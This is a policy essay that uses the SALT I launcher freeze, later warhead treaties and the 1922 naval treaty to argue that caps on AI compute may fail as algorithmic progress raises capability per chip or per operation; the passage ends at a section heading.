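# How multiple warheads outran the SALT I launcher freeze, and what that implies for caps on AI compute

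## Counted units and capability per unit

Arms treaties and technology rules often restrain a dangerous capability by limiting the number of physical things that produce it. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers, but the negotiations put no restriction on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. Warhead totals then rose steeply. Some current rules and proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) similarly count the specialised chips that run AI systems, or the arithmetic operations used to train one. AI capability might still grow under such limits as each chip or operation achieves more, much as warhead totals grew under the launcher freeze.

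Both cases rest on one identity:

total capability = number of counted units × capability per unit

The counted unit is whatever negotiators write the limit in, such as launchers, tons of warship, chips or operations. Capability per unit is how much of the feared effect one such unit delivers. The total effect equals the count times capability per unit by definition, because capability per unit is the total divided by the count. This definition allows capability per unit to change after a treaty fixes the count.

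Suppose a country has 1,000 launchers, each with a single-warhead missile, and wants 1,500 warheads. It can build 500 more launchers or put three-warhead missiles into 250 of its existing ones. Without a treaty, it will choose the cheaper option or mix the two. A freeze at 1,000 launchers outlaws the first option, so all the money meant for growth goes to the second. A cap raises the return on improving each unit in the sense that it removes the competing use of the money.

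A cap can also reduce the absolute gain from improving each unit. One extra warhead per missile adds 1,000 warheads to a force of 1,000 launchers but only 500 to a force of 500, so a cap well below current levels makes each improvement less valuable. A cap at current levels pushes the parties towards better units without reducing that gain.

### Launchers and warheads

A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that fires a ballistic missile. SALT II, the successor treaty, defines launchers of intercontinental missiles as land-based launchers of ballistic missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, according to the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. The warhead is the nuclear explosive. It travels inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere.

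MIRV stands for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, meaning several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. The main rocket lifts a small manoeuvring stage, called the bus, into space. The bus has its own small motors and a guidance computer. It steers onto a course that would end at the first target and releases one re-entry vehicle, which falls the rest of the way unpowered. It then shifts course towards the next target, releases another, and repeats this until it is empty. The fuel on the bus limits how far apart the targets can be, generally to a few hundred kilometres.

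An older design also carries several warheads but scatters them around a single aiming point, so each missile does more damage there but still threatens only one target. Capability per unit therefore depends on which effect people fear. The American Minuteman III missile carried three warheads of about 170 kilotons each, while its predecessor carried one of 1,200 kilotons. The change cut the explosive energy per launcher by more than half but tripled the number of targets each launcher could threaten.

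### Compute, chips and algorithms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training as it works through large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take care to separate this total from a chip's speed, which is a number of FLOP per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and a thousand of them perform a thousand times as many. (This is simplified, because real training runs do not reach a chip's rated speed.)

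By AI chips, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, mean high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI uses. Chips are a capacity to do work and FLOP are work done, so a modest cluster can reach a large FLOP total if its owner is willing to wait. For a limit written in chips, the identity therefore has three factors:

total capability = chips × FLOP per chip × capability per FLOP

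Faster chips raise the middle factor. A limit on the number of chips does not account for this increase, but a limit measured in FLOP does. Neither limit constrains the last factor.

The last factor grows through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress in two ways, as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or as a rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model performance p as a function of the compute budget b, p = f(b), where f improves over time, so the same b yields a higher p each year. Both effects matter for a compute cap, because a developer at the cap gets better models every year, and developers well below it can eventually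 reach a level of performance that once needed a budget above it.

The multiplication in the identity looks doubtful here because AI capability has no agreed unit, whereas a warhead total is a plain number. One repair is to measure capability in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) does this with the compute-equivalent gain. If a new training method needs only C/f(C) operations to match what an old one achieves with C, the gain is f(C). Where the gain is 4 at every scale, a developer using the new method with a budget of C reaches what used to take 4C, and the identity works with FLOP as the counted unit. According to the paper, however, the gain can vary with scale, so an innovation may be worth more in a large run than in a small one. In that case, FLOP and capability per FLOP are not fully independent, and a low enough cap on FLOP would hold down both.

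Counted units and capability per unit are also linked because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested the strength of this link by cataloguing past innovations and working out what fraction fell below various caps on the operations or hardware used to develop them. It concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This evidence covers past discoveries, and later ones may need larger experiments. Still, it suggests that a cap on compute leaves capability per unit mostly free to grow.

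Two other techniques raise capability while adding little or nothing to a model's own training compute. In inference scaling, a trained model is given more compute when it produces answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how the model can use this compute to write out intermediate steps and solve harder problems. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher that already exists. It does, however, spread capability to people with far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both techniques among the things that thresholds on training compute fail to capture.

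Inference scaling has no close equivalent in missiles. The warheads on a missile are fixed before launch, while the owner of a trained model can decide how much compute to use each time they run it. A limit on training FLOP does not affect that choice, but a limit on the number of chips does, because training and inference use the same chips.

### Caps and thresholds

Compute rules come in two forms that the literature often calls by the same name. A compute cap forbids training above a stated amount of compute, or holding more than a stated number of chips. A compute threshold allows training at any size but imposes duties above a stated amount of compute.

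Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a cap, although he calls it a threshold. States would prohibit training runs above a specified size and gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Heim and Koessler defend an actual threshold, which serves as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer testing. They argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines an intermediate arrangement, a US–Chinese agreement that would prohibit large runs unless the party declares them and accepts monitoring. This would give the parties warning, which he calls a weaker bargain than a cap.

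A compute cap gives developers a stronger incentive to improve their algorithms than a threshold does, because better algorithms are the only lawful way to build a stronger model under a cap. A developer facing a threshold can instead buy more compute and accept the duties that come with crossing it, so the threshold raises the value of efficiency only by what those duties cost. The SALT I comparison therefore applies most strongly to caps. Algorithmic progress also weakens thresholds, but it does so by letting models that deserve closer scrutiny fall below them.

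### Where a limit can bite

The count is one of five places where a rule can take hold.

| The limit applies to | Arms example | AI example | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count | Number of launchers | Number of chips, or training FLOP | What each unit can do |
| A property of each unit | Calibre of a ship's guns | Speed of a chip | Properties the rule does not name |
| The test | Ban on certain test explosions | Conditions on testing a model before deployment | Whatever developers can trust or use untested |
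| The measured capability | Range of a missile | What a model can do in an evaluation | Abilities the measurement misses |
| The research that improves units | Restraint in developing new types | Ban on work that makes training more efficient | Work nobody detects, and everything already known |

One treaty can use several of these at once. In SALT II the parties undertook to limit arms "quantitatively and qualitatively" and to show restraint in developing new types. The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* also defines a heavy missile partly by its throw-weight, the mass it can send towards a target. This unit-property limit indirectly affects how many warheads a missile can carry, since each warhead adds weight. The same text classes a launcher as a MIRV launcher if it belongs to a type "developed and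 tested" for MIRV missiles. Inspectors can then count launchers by what their type has been tested for, since they cannot see from outside how many warheads a missile carries.

For AI, a limit on measured capability seems like the direct answer, because it would apply to what a model can do regardless of what went into it. Heim and Koessler accept that capability evaluations track risk better than compute does, but they object that evaluations are much harder to carry out and can't be done until there is a model to evaluate. Barnett would instead keep the cap on compute and slow the growth of capability per unit by having states restrict work on general-purpose AI capabilities and on distributed training (spreading one training run over many separate sites). He argues that some such restriction would probably be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI progress back for more than a few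 months.

### Why governments count

Counts attract negotiators because both sides can agree on a number, see the thing it refers to and check the total.

An agreement is easier to reach if the parties don't first have to define danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that the ideal agreement might make development depend on an approved safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). But they find that goal hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood, so they use a limit on training compute as a stand-in.

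A missile silo is easy to see because it is large and stays where it is. A big training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling, and Daley calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished. Inspectors could use quite low-tech methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin doing this immediately, given physical access.

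The comparison with launchers works better for chips than for FLOP, because a chip count, like a launcher count, is a count of hardware. A FLOP total depends on what the chips have been doing, and the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. An inspector may have to look at the workload to confirm that a run stayed under the cap, and Daley warns that this could reveal a good deal that the other side has reason to hide.

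Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect them, how easily a government can deny access to them, how easily anyone can quantify them, and how few suppliers produce them. Compute scores high on all four. Algorithms score low on detection and on denying access, and medium on the other two. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they make a strong case for starting with compute. They also show why the SALT I problem is likely to recur, because governments will cap the input they can see and leave free the one whose growth they are least able to watch.

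### Three ways a count fails

When capability per unit outruns a cap, the reason matters, because the remedy depends on it.

The first possibility is that negotiators know about an improvement and deliberately leave it out, because one side wants to keep it or because they cannot agree on how to verify it. The United States had already tested MIRVs when the SALT talks opened, so ignorance does not explain why SALT I left them out. Better drafting does not fix this kind of omission, because the parties have to want the limit.

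An improvement is unforeseen when drafters assume that a unit will keep delivering roughly what it does now, and someone then finds a method they had not thought of. Barnett discusses, as a more speculative danger, a new AI paradigm efficient enough to make limits on training compute obsolete. Drafters can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be, by setting the limit low or by giving an institution the power to change it. Steady algorithmic progress is no longer unforeseen. Its exact speed is uncertain, but everyone drafting a compute rule today knows it is happening, so a rule that makes no provision for it is a case of omission.

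The third way is to design to the rule, keeping a product just inside the limit while preserving as much as possible of what the limit was meant to prevent. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who holds that a FLOP threshold encourages providers to optimise models "to fall under the threshold without necessarily making those models less dangerous." The paper also examines techniques that developers could use in this way, including distillation and heavier use of inference compute. The remedy is to write the rule so that it also counts the workaround.

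Heim and Koessler are less worried about evasion. They argue that a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold, using the same architecture and training method, generally ends up with a less capable and therefore less risky model. They see efficiency gains as gradual progress in the field rather than active circumvention. Their argument is persuasive for a developer who simply trains less, but weaker for distillation, where the student model benefits from compute that someone else used to train the teacher.

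It will often be hard to tell whether an AI developer is designing around a compute cap or making ordinary progress. A missile designer had no commercial reason to replace one warhead with ten, but a developer who needs less compute for the same result saves money with or without a cap. One company can therefore use a technique to evade the cap while another uses it to cut costs, and an inspector who sees only the FLOP total cannot tell which is happening.

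## The SALT I launcher freeze and multiple warheads

SALT I consists of two documents that Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years from its entry into force on 3 October 1972, while the two governments negotiated fuller limits. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the Interim Agreement as a "holding action", and the State Department (1972), in its letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, called it limited in scope and time.

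### What the agreement froze

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. They also could not convert launchers for light missiles, or for types older than 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. A protocol limited the United States to 710 submarine launchers on 44 modern boats and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. To reach these ceilings, each side had to scrap one older launcher for every new submarine tube above a starting level of 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union.

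No article mentions warheads or bombers. Article IV allows both sides to modernise and replace their missiles.

Later accounts disagree about the totals, partly because the agreement banned construction of new land-based launchers and so didn't need to state a total for them. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the official history of the US Defense Secretary's office, counts 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based launchers. It also gives the United States 744 submarine launchers, compared with 710 in the protocol. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, puts the Soviet land-based total at 1,607 and treats the starting levels of 656 American and 740 Soviet submarine launchers as the ceilings. With the protocol's starting levels and the official history's land-based figures, the freeze stood at 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones. The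 scrapping rule kept those totals constant. To go up to 710 submarine launchers, for example, the United States would have had to give up 54 old land-based ones.

The agreement limited launchers because of how each side planned to check the other's compliance. Article V provides for no inspectors and relies on "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, which can count silos but not warheads.

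SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 648 more launchers than the United States, and American officials defended the gap by pointing to the greater capability of each American launcher. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the debate at home, cite American "warhead superiority" in explaining why the talks had not produced cuts to equal numbers. The bargain therefore depended on an American advantage in warheads per launcher that the agreement did nothing to preserve. Once Soviet missiles carried multiple warheads too, the Soviet Union would have the same technology and more launchers.

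### The rule on silos

The Interim Agreement did contain one unit-property limit. The two delegations agreed that modernisation would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of land-based silos, and they defined a significant increase as anything above 10 to 15 percent. They did not say whether the allowance applied to a silo's depth, its diameter or both. This matters because a silo is roughly a cylinder, whose volume grows with its depth and with the square of its diameter:

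- 15 percent more depth gives 15 percent more volume
- 15 percent more diameter gives 32 percent more volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32)
- 15 percent more of both gives 52 percent more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52)

SALT II later settled the question by allowing a 32 percent increase in volume, in whatever mix of depth and diameter the owner preferred.

The freeze left a larger gap because it limited silos rather than the missiles inside them. The American delegation wanted to limit missiles directly and asked for a shared definition of a "heavy" one, but the Soviet delegation refused. On the day of signing, the Americans issued their own statement that they would treat any missile significantly larger in volume than the biggest existing light missile as heavy. The statement did not bind the Soviet Union, which had not agreed to it.

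Three days earlier Brezhnev had dismissed the worry, telling the Americans, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," according to a transcript quoted in *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010). Kissinger argued similarly in *Backchannel Message*, a cable to his deputy Alexander Haig written around the time of the signing. He said the Soviets could improve the SS-11, their main light missile, but the silo limit would constrain them and the American statement had put them on notice.

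Soviet designers fitted larger missiles into silos of the permitted size. The SS-19, which replaced many SS-11s, was considerably larger and filled much more of its silo. It lifted at least three times the payload and carried six MIRV warheads, while the SS-11 could threaten only one target. Another replacement, the SS-17, used compressed gas to push the missile out of the silo before its engine lit, so the silo no longer needed space for the exhaust. The SS-19 was a heavy missile under the American statement, but the agreed text permitted both the missile and its silo, so Washington could protest but could not show a violation. SALT II later defined heavy missiles as those larger than the SS-19.

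The Soviet Union designed the SS-19 to fit the rule. The negotiators had limited silo size, which satellites could measure, and hoped that this would hold down the property they cared about. It limited missile size, but only loosely. Replacing 100 SS-11s with 100 SS-19s raised the number of separately aimed warheads from 100 to 600 without adding a launcher.

### Warheads per launcher

In June 1972 Haig wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to defend the agreement. According to Kieninger's account of the letter, the 1,710 American missiles accounted for about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. Those figures work out to about 3.5 warheads per American launcher and 1.6 per Soviet one.

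Neither ratio can describe separately aimed missile warheads in 1972. The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs only in 1974, so its 2,358 launchers could threaten at most 2,358 separate targets. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* give the Minuteman force, nearly all of the American land-based missiles, about 1,100 re-entry vehicles before its conversion to MIRVs and 2,100 after it. Even with the higher number, the 656 submarine launchers would have had to carry about 3,750 warheads to reach Haig's American total, and most of those launchers still held Polaris missiles, which had no MIRVs. Haig's totals probably include bomber weapons, clustered warheads that share one aiming point, or deployments planned for later years. The US Defense Department's total for mid-1972, including bombers, was about 5,700, close to his American number. His figures are therefore a poor baseline for measuring changes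 per launcher.

Better data come from SALT II, for which the two governments exchanged official counts in June 1979. The United States declared 1,054 land-based launchers, 550 of them for MIRV missiles, and 656 submarine launchers, 496 of them for MIRV missiles. The land-based MIRV missile, the Minuteman III, carried three warheads. Its submarine counterpart, Poseidon, usually carried about ten. With one warhead on every other missile, the American total was:

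(550 × 3) + (504 × 1) + (496 × 10) + (160 × 1) = 7,274

The Soviet Union declared 1,398 land-based launchers, 608 of them for MIRV missiles, and 950 submarine launchers, 144 of them for MIRV missiles. Soviet missile types varied more in how many warheads they carried. With four warheads on each land-based MIRV missile and three on each submarine one, the total comes to about 4,500. With the largest loads, ten and seven, it comes to about 8,700. American estimates at the time put the whole Soviet strategic force at about 5,000 warheads at the start of 1979 and 6,000 a year later, including a few hundred bomber weapons, so the actual total was nearer the low end.

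| Force | Missile launchers | Launchers for MIRV missiles | Separately aimed missile warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1970 | 1,710 | 0 | 1,710 | 1.0 |
| United States, June 1979 | 1,710 | 1,046 | about 7,300 | 4.3 |
| Soviet Union, May 1972 | 2,358 | 0 | about 2,400 | 1.0 |
| Soviet Union, June 1979 | 2,348 | 752 | about 5,000 to 6,000 | 2.1 to 2.6 |

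The earlier rows assume one separately aimed warhead per launcher, because neither side had yet deployed MIRVs. The number of American launchers did not change, but the number of warheads on them more than quadrupled. The number of Soviet launchers fell by ten, while the number of warheads at least doubled.

Unlike the launcher count, the warhead count is inexact. A Poseidon missile could carry up to 14 warheads, and if every one had carried 14, the American total would have been almost 2,000 higher. Anyone who wanted to limit warheads in 1972 would have faced that uncertainty.

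### What officials expected

American officials had described this outcome three years before the agreement. Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the SALT delegation, raised it on 19 June 1969 at a meeting of the Review Group, a White House committee. A general representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that controlling technology was neither feasible nor desirable. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for that day, Smith answered that arms control made no sense on that principle. He said that if agreements left technology alone, the arms race could continue and might even cost more.

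Smith gave the best-known version of this argument four weeks later, when he said that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and that the negotiators might fool themselves into thinking they had achieved something. Kieninger, whose title comes from this remark, dates it to June 1969 in his text, but the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* date it to 17 July. The minutes are a note-taker's summary, so the exact words may not be Smith's. They also show that Kissinger, who chaired the meeting as Nixon's national security adviser, understood the argument, because he later summed up the case for a comprehensive agreement in nearly the same terms.

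That June, Nixon asked why MIRVs mattered and whether the point was to hit more targets, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that it was. Smith asked whether both countries would be better off with MIRVs in ten years. He thought both would be worse off, because Soviet missiles could lift more. His agency forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on the SS-9, its largest missile. The SS-18, which replaced the SS-9, carried eight or ten by then.

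The warning came up again when Nixon signed SALT I. Senator Henry Jackson, the agreement's leading critic in Congress, objected that it left the Soviets free to multiply their warheads. Kissinger conceded to Haig that the United States had "a problem" here, but thought SALT I could not have solved it without a ban on MIRVs, and he called such a ban unobtainable.

He was more confident on 15 June 1972, when he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement had confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. He expected the American lead in warheads to last for the life of the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. It did, and the United States still had more missile warheads in 1979, after the agreement's five-year term had ended. But most of them were on submarines. On land the Soviets led in 1979, with about 3,200 warheads by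 even the lowest estimate above, compared with 2,154 for the United States. Land-based missiles were more accurate and posed the main danger to the other side's silos. According to Kieninger, the Soviets had been adding about 500 warheads a year to theirs since 1974.

Kissinger changed his mind as these deployments began. He told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In a March 1983 essay for *Time*, he concluded that MIRVs had doomed the SALT approach and argued for a return to single-warhead missiles.

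### Whether the freeze caused the growth

The United States was developing multiple warheads years before the launcher freeze. The dates therefore support the simple story, in which a treaty caps launchers and the arms race moves into warheads, much less well than the table does. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, according to Kieninger, and the first flight test took place on 16 August 1968. The SALT talks opened in November 1969. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in 1970, two years before the freeze.

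The number of American launchers had also stopped rising before any treaty required it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* dates the plateau to 1967, and the *Special SALT BriefNotes* say that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers. The government was free to buy either launchers or warheads, and it bought warheads because MIRVs were a cheap way to threaten more targets and could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The freeze at 1,710 launchers ruled out an option the government had already declined. The rise from 1.0 to 4.3 warheads per American launcher would very probably have happened without the freeze.

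The Soviet case is less clear, because the freeze did stop a buildup of launchers. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) cites an estimate of 900 Soviet land-based launchers in 1968. By 1972 there were about 1,600, a rise of almost 200 a year. The freeze may have shifted some money from adding launchers to improving missiles. But the Soviet Union had approved development of the SS-18 and SS-19 by 1970, and its military had strong reasons to copy MIRVs, which the United States had already deployed. At most, the freeze led the Soviet Union to deploy MIRVs somewhat sooner or in larger numbers.

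American domestic politics offers firmer support for Smith's idea of diversion. According to an analysis from the time in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs accepted the agreements only on condition that research and modernisation continued vigorously, with money for the B-1 bomber and the new submarine programme that became Trident. Through this condition, the treaty did help to push money into weapons it permitted. Kieninger goes further, arguing that SALT I spurred the arms race. That seems right for some of the spending, but too strong for MIRVs, which both countries were already developing.

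MIRVs stayed out of the agreement partly because of the Joint Chiefs, who had accepted most of the negotiating options in 1969 on the understanding that none would restrict technology. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on MIRVs that summer, and its report has a section on their "point of no return". Kissinger's claim that a ban was unobtainable is partly true, since a ban on deployment required on-site inspections, which the Soviets refused. But the administration also wanted to keep its lead, and the Joint Chiefs opposed even a ban on flight tests, which might have been verifiable by satellite and radar.

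The SALT I history therefore shows that a cap on one factor cannot hold down the total while the other factor is already rising for reasons unrelated to the cap. This applies to a compute cap because algorithmic progress is already rising in this way. The history gives little evidence that capping a count speeds up improvement in each unit.

### The case for the freeze

Defenders of the agreement rightly compared it with no agreement at all. Jackson complained that the freeze locked in a Soviet advantage in missile payload. Kissinger replied that without it the advantage would have grown, because the Soviets were building launchers and the United States was not. He argued that the agreement stopped no American programme and left Trident fully protected. It held the Soviet submarine force about 25 boats below what the Soviets could otherwise have built, and required them to give up older launchers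 in exchange for new boats.

He applied the same reasoning to warheads. The Soviets could not put MIRVs on launchers they had not built, so the freeze made the warhead problem less severe even though it did not limit warheads. The size of this effect depends on what the Soviets would otherwise have done. If they had kept adding 200 land-based launchers a year for the five years of the agreement, they would have had 1,000 more. At the 1979 average of at least 2.3 warheads per land-based launcher, that is at least 2,300 more warheads. This estimate is generous, because the Soviets might well have slowed down anyway, as the United States had in 1967, and building more silos would have left them less money for new missiles to put in them.

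Kissinger cited the limit on the SS-9, a heavy Soviet missile, as a success of the agreement. It held the number of heavy missile launchers at about 300 and banned the Soviets from converting launchers for lighter missiles into more of them. But once the SS-18, with ten warheads per missile, replaced the SS-9, the same launchers could hold about 3,000 warheads. The cap prevented a larger buildup, but it still allowed a tenfold increase in warheads on the missiles that most worried the Americans.

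The freeze also had value as a first step. The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide their launchers from those satellites, and they set up a permanent commission to discuss suspected breaches. Later treaties built on these promises and on the commission. The freeze was also meant to last only five years, which is a short time to keep a flawed limit if a better one replaces it.

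### From launchers to warheads

The first attempt at a better limit still counted launchers but put those with MIRV missiles in a separate category. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed that each side could have at most 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which at most 1,320 could carry MIRVs. This required a way to tell which launchers counted towards the 1,320. Kissinger (1975), in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, reported that the Soviets had made a major move towards a rule based on how a missile type had been tested.

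The ceiling of 1,320 MIRV missiles was too high to change much. Five years later both countries were still below it, with 1,046 launchers for MIRV missiles in the United States and 752 in the Soviet Union. The ceiling also didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so 1,320 missiles with ten warheads each could carry 13,200. Negotiators hoped for a full treaty before the Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, the date given in the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, but they did not finish SALT II until June 1979. SALT II added lower ceilings for MIRV missiles and limits on the number of warheads per missile, but the US Senate never approved it.

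START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carried them. Each side could have up to 6,000 warheads on at most 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 4,900 of the warheads on ballistic missiles. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, such as three for a Minuteman III and ten for an SS-18. MIRVs were still legal, but replacing a single-warhead missile with a ten-warhead one now added nine warheads to a country's count.

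The new count depended on access that Moscow had refused twenty years earlier. START I let inspectors visit missile bases and check that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to its type. The count still had a gap, because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. The parties openly accepted this undercount, partly because bombers take hours to arrive, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

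A ceiling on warheads also did not limit how a country distributed them across its missiles, which affected the risk of war. Suppose that each side has 100 missile silos and that an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles with 20 of its own, using 200 warheads to eliminate 1,000. If every missile carries one warhead, the same attack requires 200 missiles, more than the attacker has, and would eliminate only 100 warheads. MIRVs in silos therefore give an advantage to the side that fires first, even when both sides have the same number of warheads.

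START II, signed in January 1993, was meant to remove this incentive by banning MIRVs on land-based missiles. It would also have lowered the warhead ceiling to between 3,000 and 3,500, but it never took effect. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on condition that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it.

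New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It counted warheads more exactly than START I, which had used a fixed number for each missile type. The two governments reported how many warheads their missiles actually carried, and inspectors could check individual missiles against the reports. Each bomber still counted as one warhead. The treaty did not bring back START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, so Russia could keep them as long as it stayed under the total. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the legal limits on launchers and warheads and the right to inspect them.

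## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

SALT I capped the number of launchers but, apart from its loose rule on silos, did not restrict what each one carried. Fifty years earlier, on 6 February 1922, the main naval powers (the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy) had signed a stricter agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty limited both the total tonnage of their battle fleets and the size and guns of each ship.

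### What the Washington Treaty limited

The treaty treated warships as three classes. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, which carried battleship guns but gave up armour for speed. Aircraft carriers, still experimental in 1922, formed a class of their own. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines made up the rest. The full text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits:

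| Class | Total for each navy | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8 inches |
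| All other warships | None | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

Any new ship other than a carrier counted as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre (barrel width) above 8 inches. This stopped a navy from building a small battleship and calling it a cruiser. Shell weight grows roughly with the cube of the calibre, so a 16-inch shell weighs about eight times as much as an 8-inch one.

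The treaty limits are in tons of "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the United States objected to counting fuel. American ships had to carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific, and counting it would have used up part of their tonnage limit.

The treaty also stopped new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and named the ships that each navy could keep. The 2025 draft AI treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the naval treaty listed ships to scrap. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an existing battleship, but with minor exceptions they could not change its side armour or the calibre and number of its main guns. They could still fit better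 engines and aiming equipment, so each ship could become somewhat more capable.

### Cruisers at the limit

The 10,000-ton limit was generous, since most cruisers of the First World War displaced about half as much and carried 6-inch guns. But Britain had just built the Hawkins class, which came close to 10,000 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns, and no navy wanted a limit that outlawed its newest ships.

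The treaty set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, so a bigger cruiser cost more money but did not reduce how many others the treaty let a navy build. A navy that built 6,000-ton cruisers risked meeting 10,000-ton ones that could outrange and outlast them. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history on the website GlobalSecurity.org, says that the 10,000-ton limit therefore became a minimum for new designs as well as a maximum. It adds that the US Navy had already decided that nothing smaller was worth building for the Pacific.

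Designers then competed over how much they could fit into 10,000 tons. The first American treaty cruisers, the two ships of the Pensacola class, carried ten 8-inch guns at 32.5 knots. Their side armour was only 2.5 to 4 inches thick to save weight, and they displaced 9,100 tons, well under the limit. Japan's four Myōkō-class ships carried ten guns of almost the same calibre at 35.5 knots, with similar armour and bigger torpedoes. Chip designers have since worked to the limits in export rules in much the same way.

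Some naval officers doubted that the new 8-inch-gun cruiser was useful. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argued that it was no better as a scout than a 6-inch-gun cruiser, and worse at breaking up torpedo attacks on the battle line. The article said the ship was chiefly suited to destroying other cruisers. On this view, navies needed 8-inch cruisers largely because other navies had them.

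The historian Stephen Roskill concluded that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, found that Japan intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. Costlow (2022) quotes both historians in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. By 1930, Japan had twelve 8-inch cruisers built or under construction, and Britain had fifteen.

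The treaty may still have kept these ships smaller. A 1927 newspaper article in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, reported that most new cruisers were being built to the treaty's maximum size, but assumed they would have been even larger without it. The United States was also slow to build large cruisers. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says that Congress authorised eight in the mid-1920s but at first paid for only two.

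### The London Treaty and the 6-inch cruiser

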